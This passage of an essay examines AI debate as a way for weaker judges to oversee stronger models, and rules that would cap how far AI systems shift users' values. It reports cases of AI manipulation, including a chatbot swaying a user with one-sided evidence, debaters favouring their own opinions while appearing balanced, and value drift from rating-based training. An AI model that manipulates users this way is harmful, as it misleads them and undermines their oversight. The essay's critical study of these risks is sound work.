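Earlier results were also mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with a single adviser, even when they had strong opinions beforehand. But in their review of the field, Carro and colleagues report that short debates didn't help in the first experiments, and that debate doesn't consistently beat letting judges answer alone unless the debaters have information the judge lacks.

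The advantage of truth is less certain against much stronger systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four ways for weaker systems to oversee stronger ones. Debate did best, but every method worked less well as the stronger system improved. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that debate demands too much of the judge and can reward persuasiveness over truth. It proposes that the two systems cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simple points the judge can check.

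Even if debate gives truth an advantage, that might not help with values. The question of whether Ruth should care more about achievement may have no correct answer, unlike the question of whether a mirror-image bacterium would be dangerous. Something other than truth would then decide the debate. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), AI systems argued about subjective questions with no known correct answer, including moral ones, and were more persuasive when they defended the side they already favoured. A debate between two copies of one company's model could therefore favour that model's opinions while looking balanced.

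Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers, but an evaluator can avoid relying on either view by choosing what the advocates debate. The evaluator needs to know whether the assistant left out evidence that would have mattered to Ruth, which is much closer to a factual question than whether ambition is good. One advocate can search the records for omissions while the other defends the assistant.

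A second advocate also helps Ruth directly. If an opponent had answered the chatbot's ten one-sided reports with ten true ones from the other side, her odds would have returned to even, which was correct because the 100 reports were evenly divided. But if 80 reports had supported the claim and 20 had opposed it, seeing ten from each side would still have left her odds even, although the full set would have made her practically certain that the claim was true. Equal time can hide how unequal the evidence is, so the advocates should also have to say how much evidence they are leaving out.

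### Limiting all influence

If no test can reliably identify induced drift, a society could limit how far an AI system may change anyone's values, whether the change is good or bad. The bounded-influence rule does this by capping the distance between a person's current values and her baseline values. Its appeal is that nobody has to decide which changes are legitimate.

The strictest version would require people's values to develop exactly as they would have without the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* tests a rule of this kind and finds that, in most of its examples, a system can satisfy it only by doing nothing. The rule also prevents the system from helping people develop better than they would have alone. It would have stopped the chatbot that led a young man to reject his family's racism, and it would leave George with the hobbies he already had.

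A looser limit blocks less legitimate change, but an honest tutor may still reach it before her student has learned to enjoy mathematics, and a capable adversary can make all the change it permits serve its own purposes. Enforcing a limit also requires estimating the baseline from comparison groups, which fail once everyone is exposed.

Limiting what a chatbot can encourage would prevent more growth in people who have few other influences. If a chatbot isn't allowed to encourage Daniel to love jazz, he could still come to love it through his friend, concerts and his own curiosity. But if he does most of his reading, talking and thinking with the chatbot, the same limit could keep him from ever appreciating jazz as his friend does.

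Limits on influence seem easier to justify where an influencer reaches millions of people and profits from a particular change. For example, a company could be required to keep its chatbot from making users more dependent on its products or more favourable to loose rules for AI. The chatbot could still discuss music, ethics and religion freely. This rule would miss harmful changes that benefit nobody, such as those caused by training on thumbs-up ratings, and a company may hide what it stands to gain. But it would leave most personal growth unrestricted, and outsiders could check compliance without deciding what anyone ought to value.
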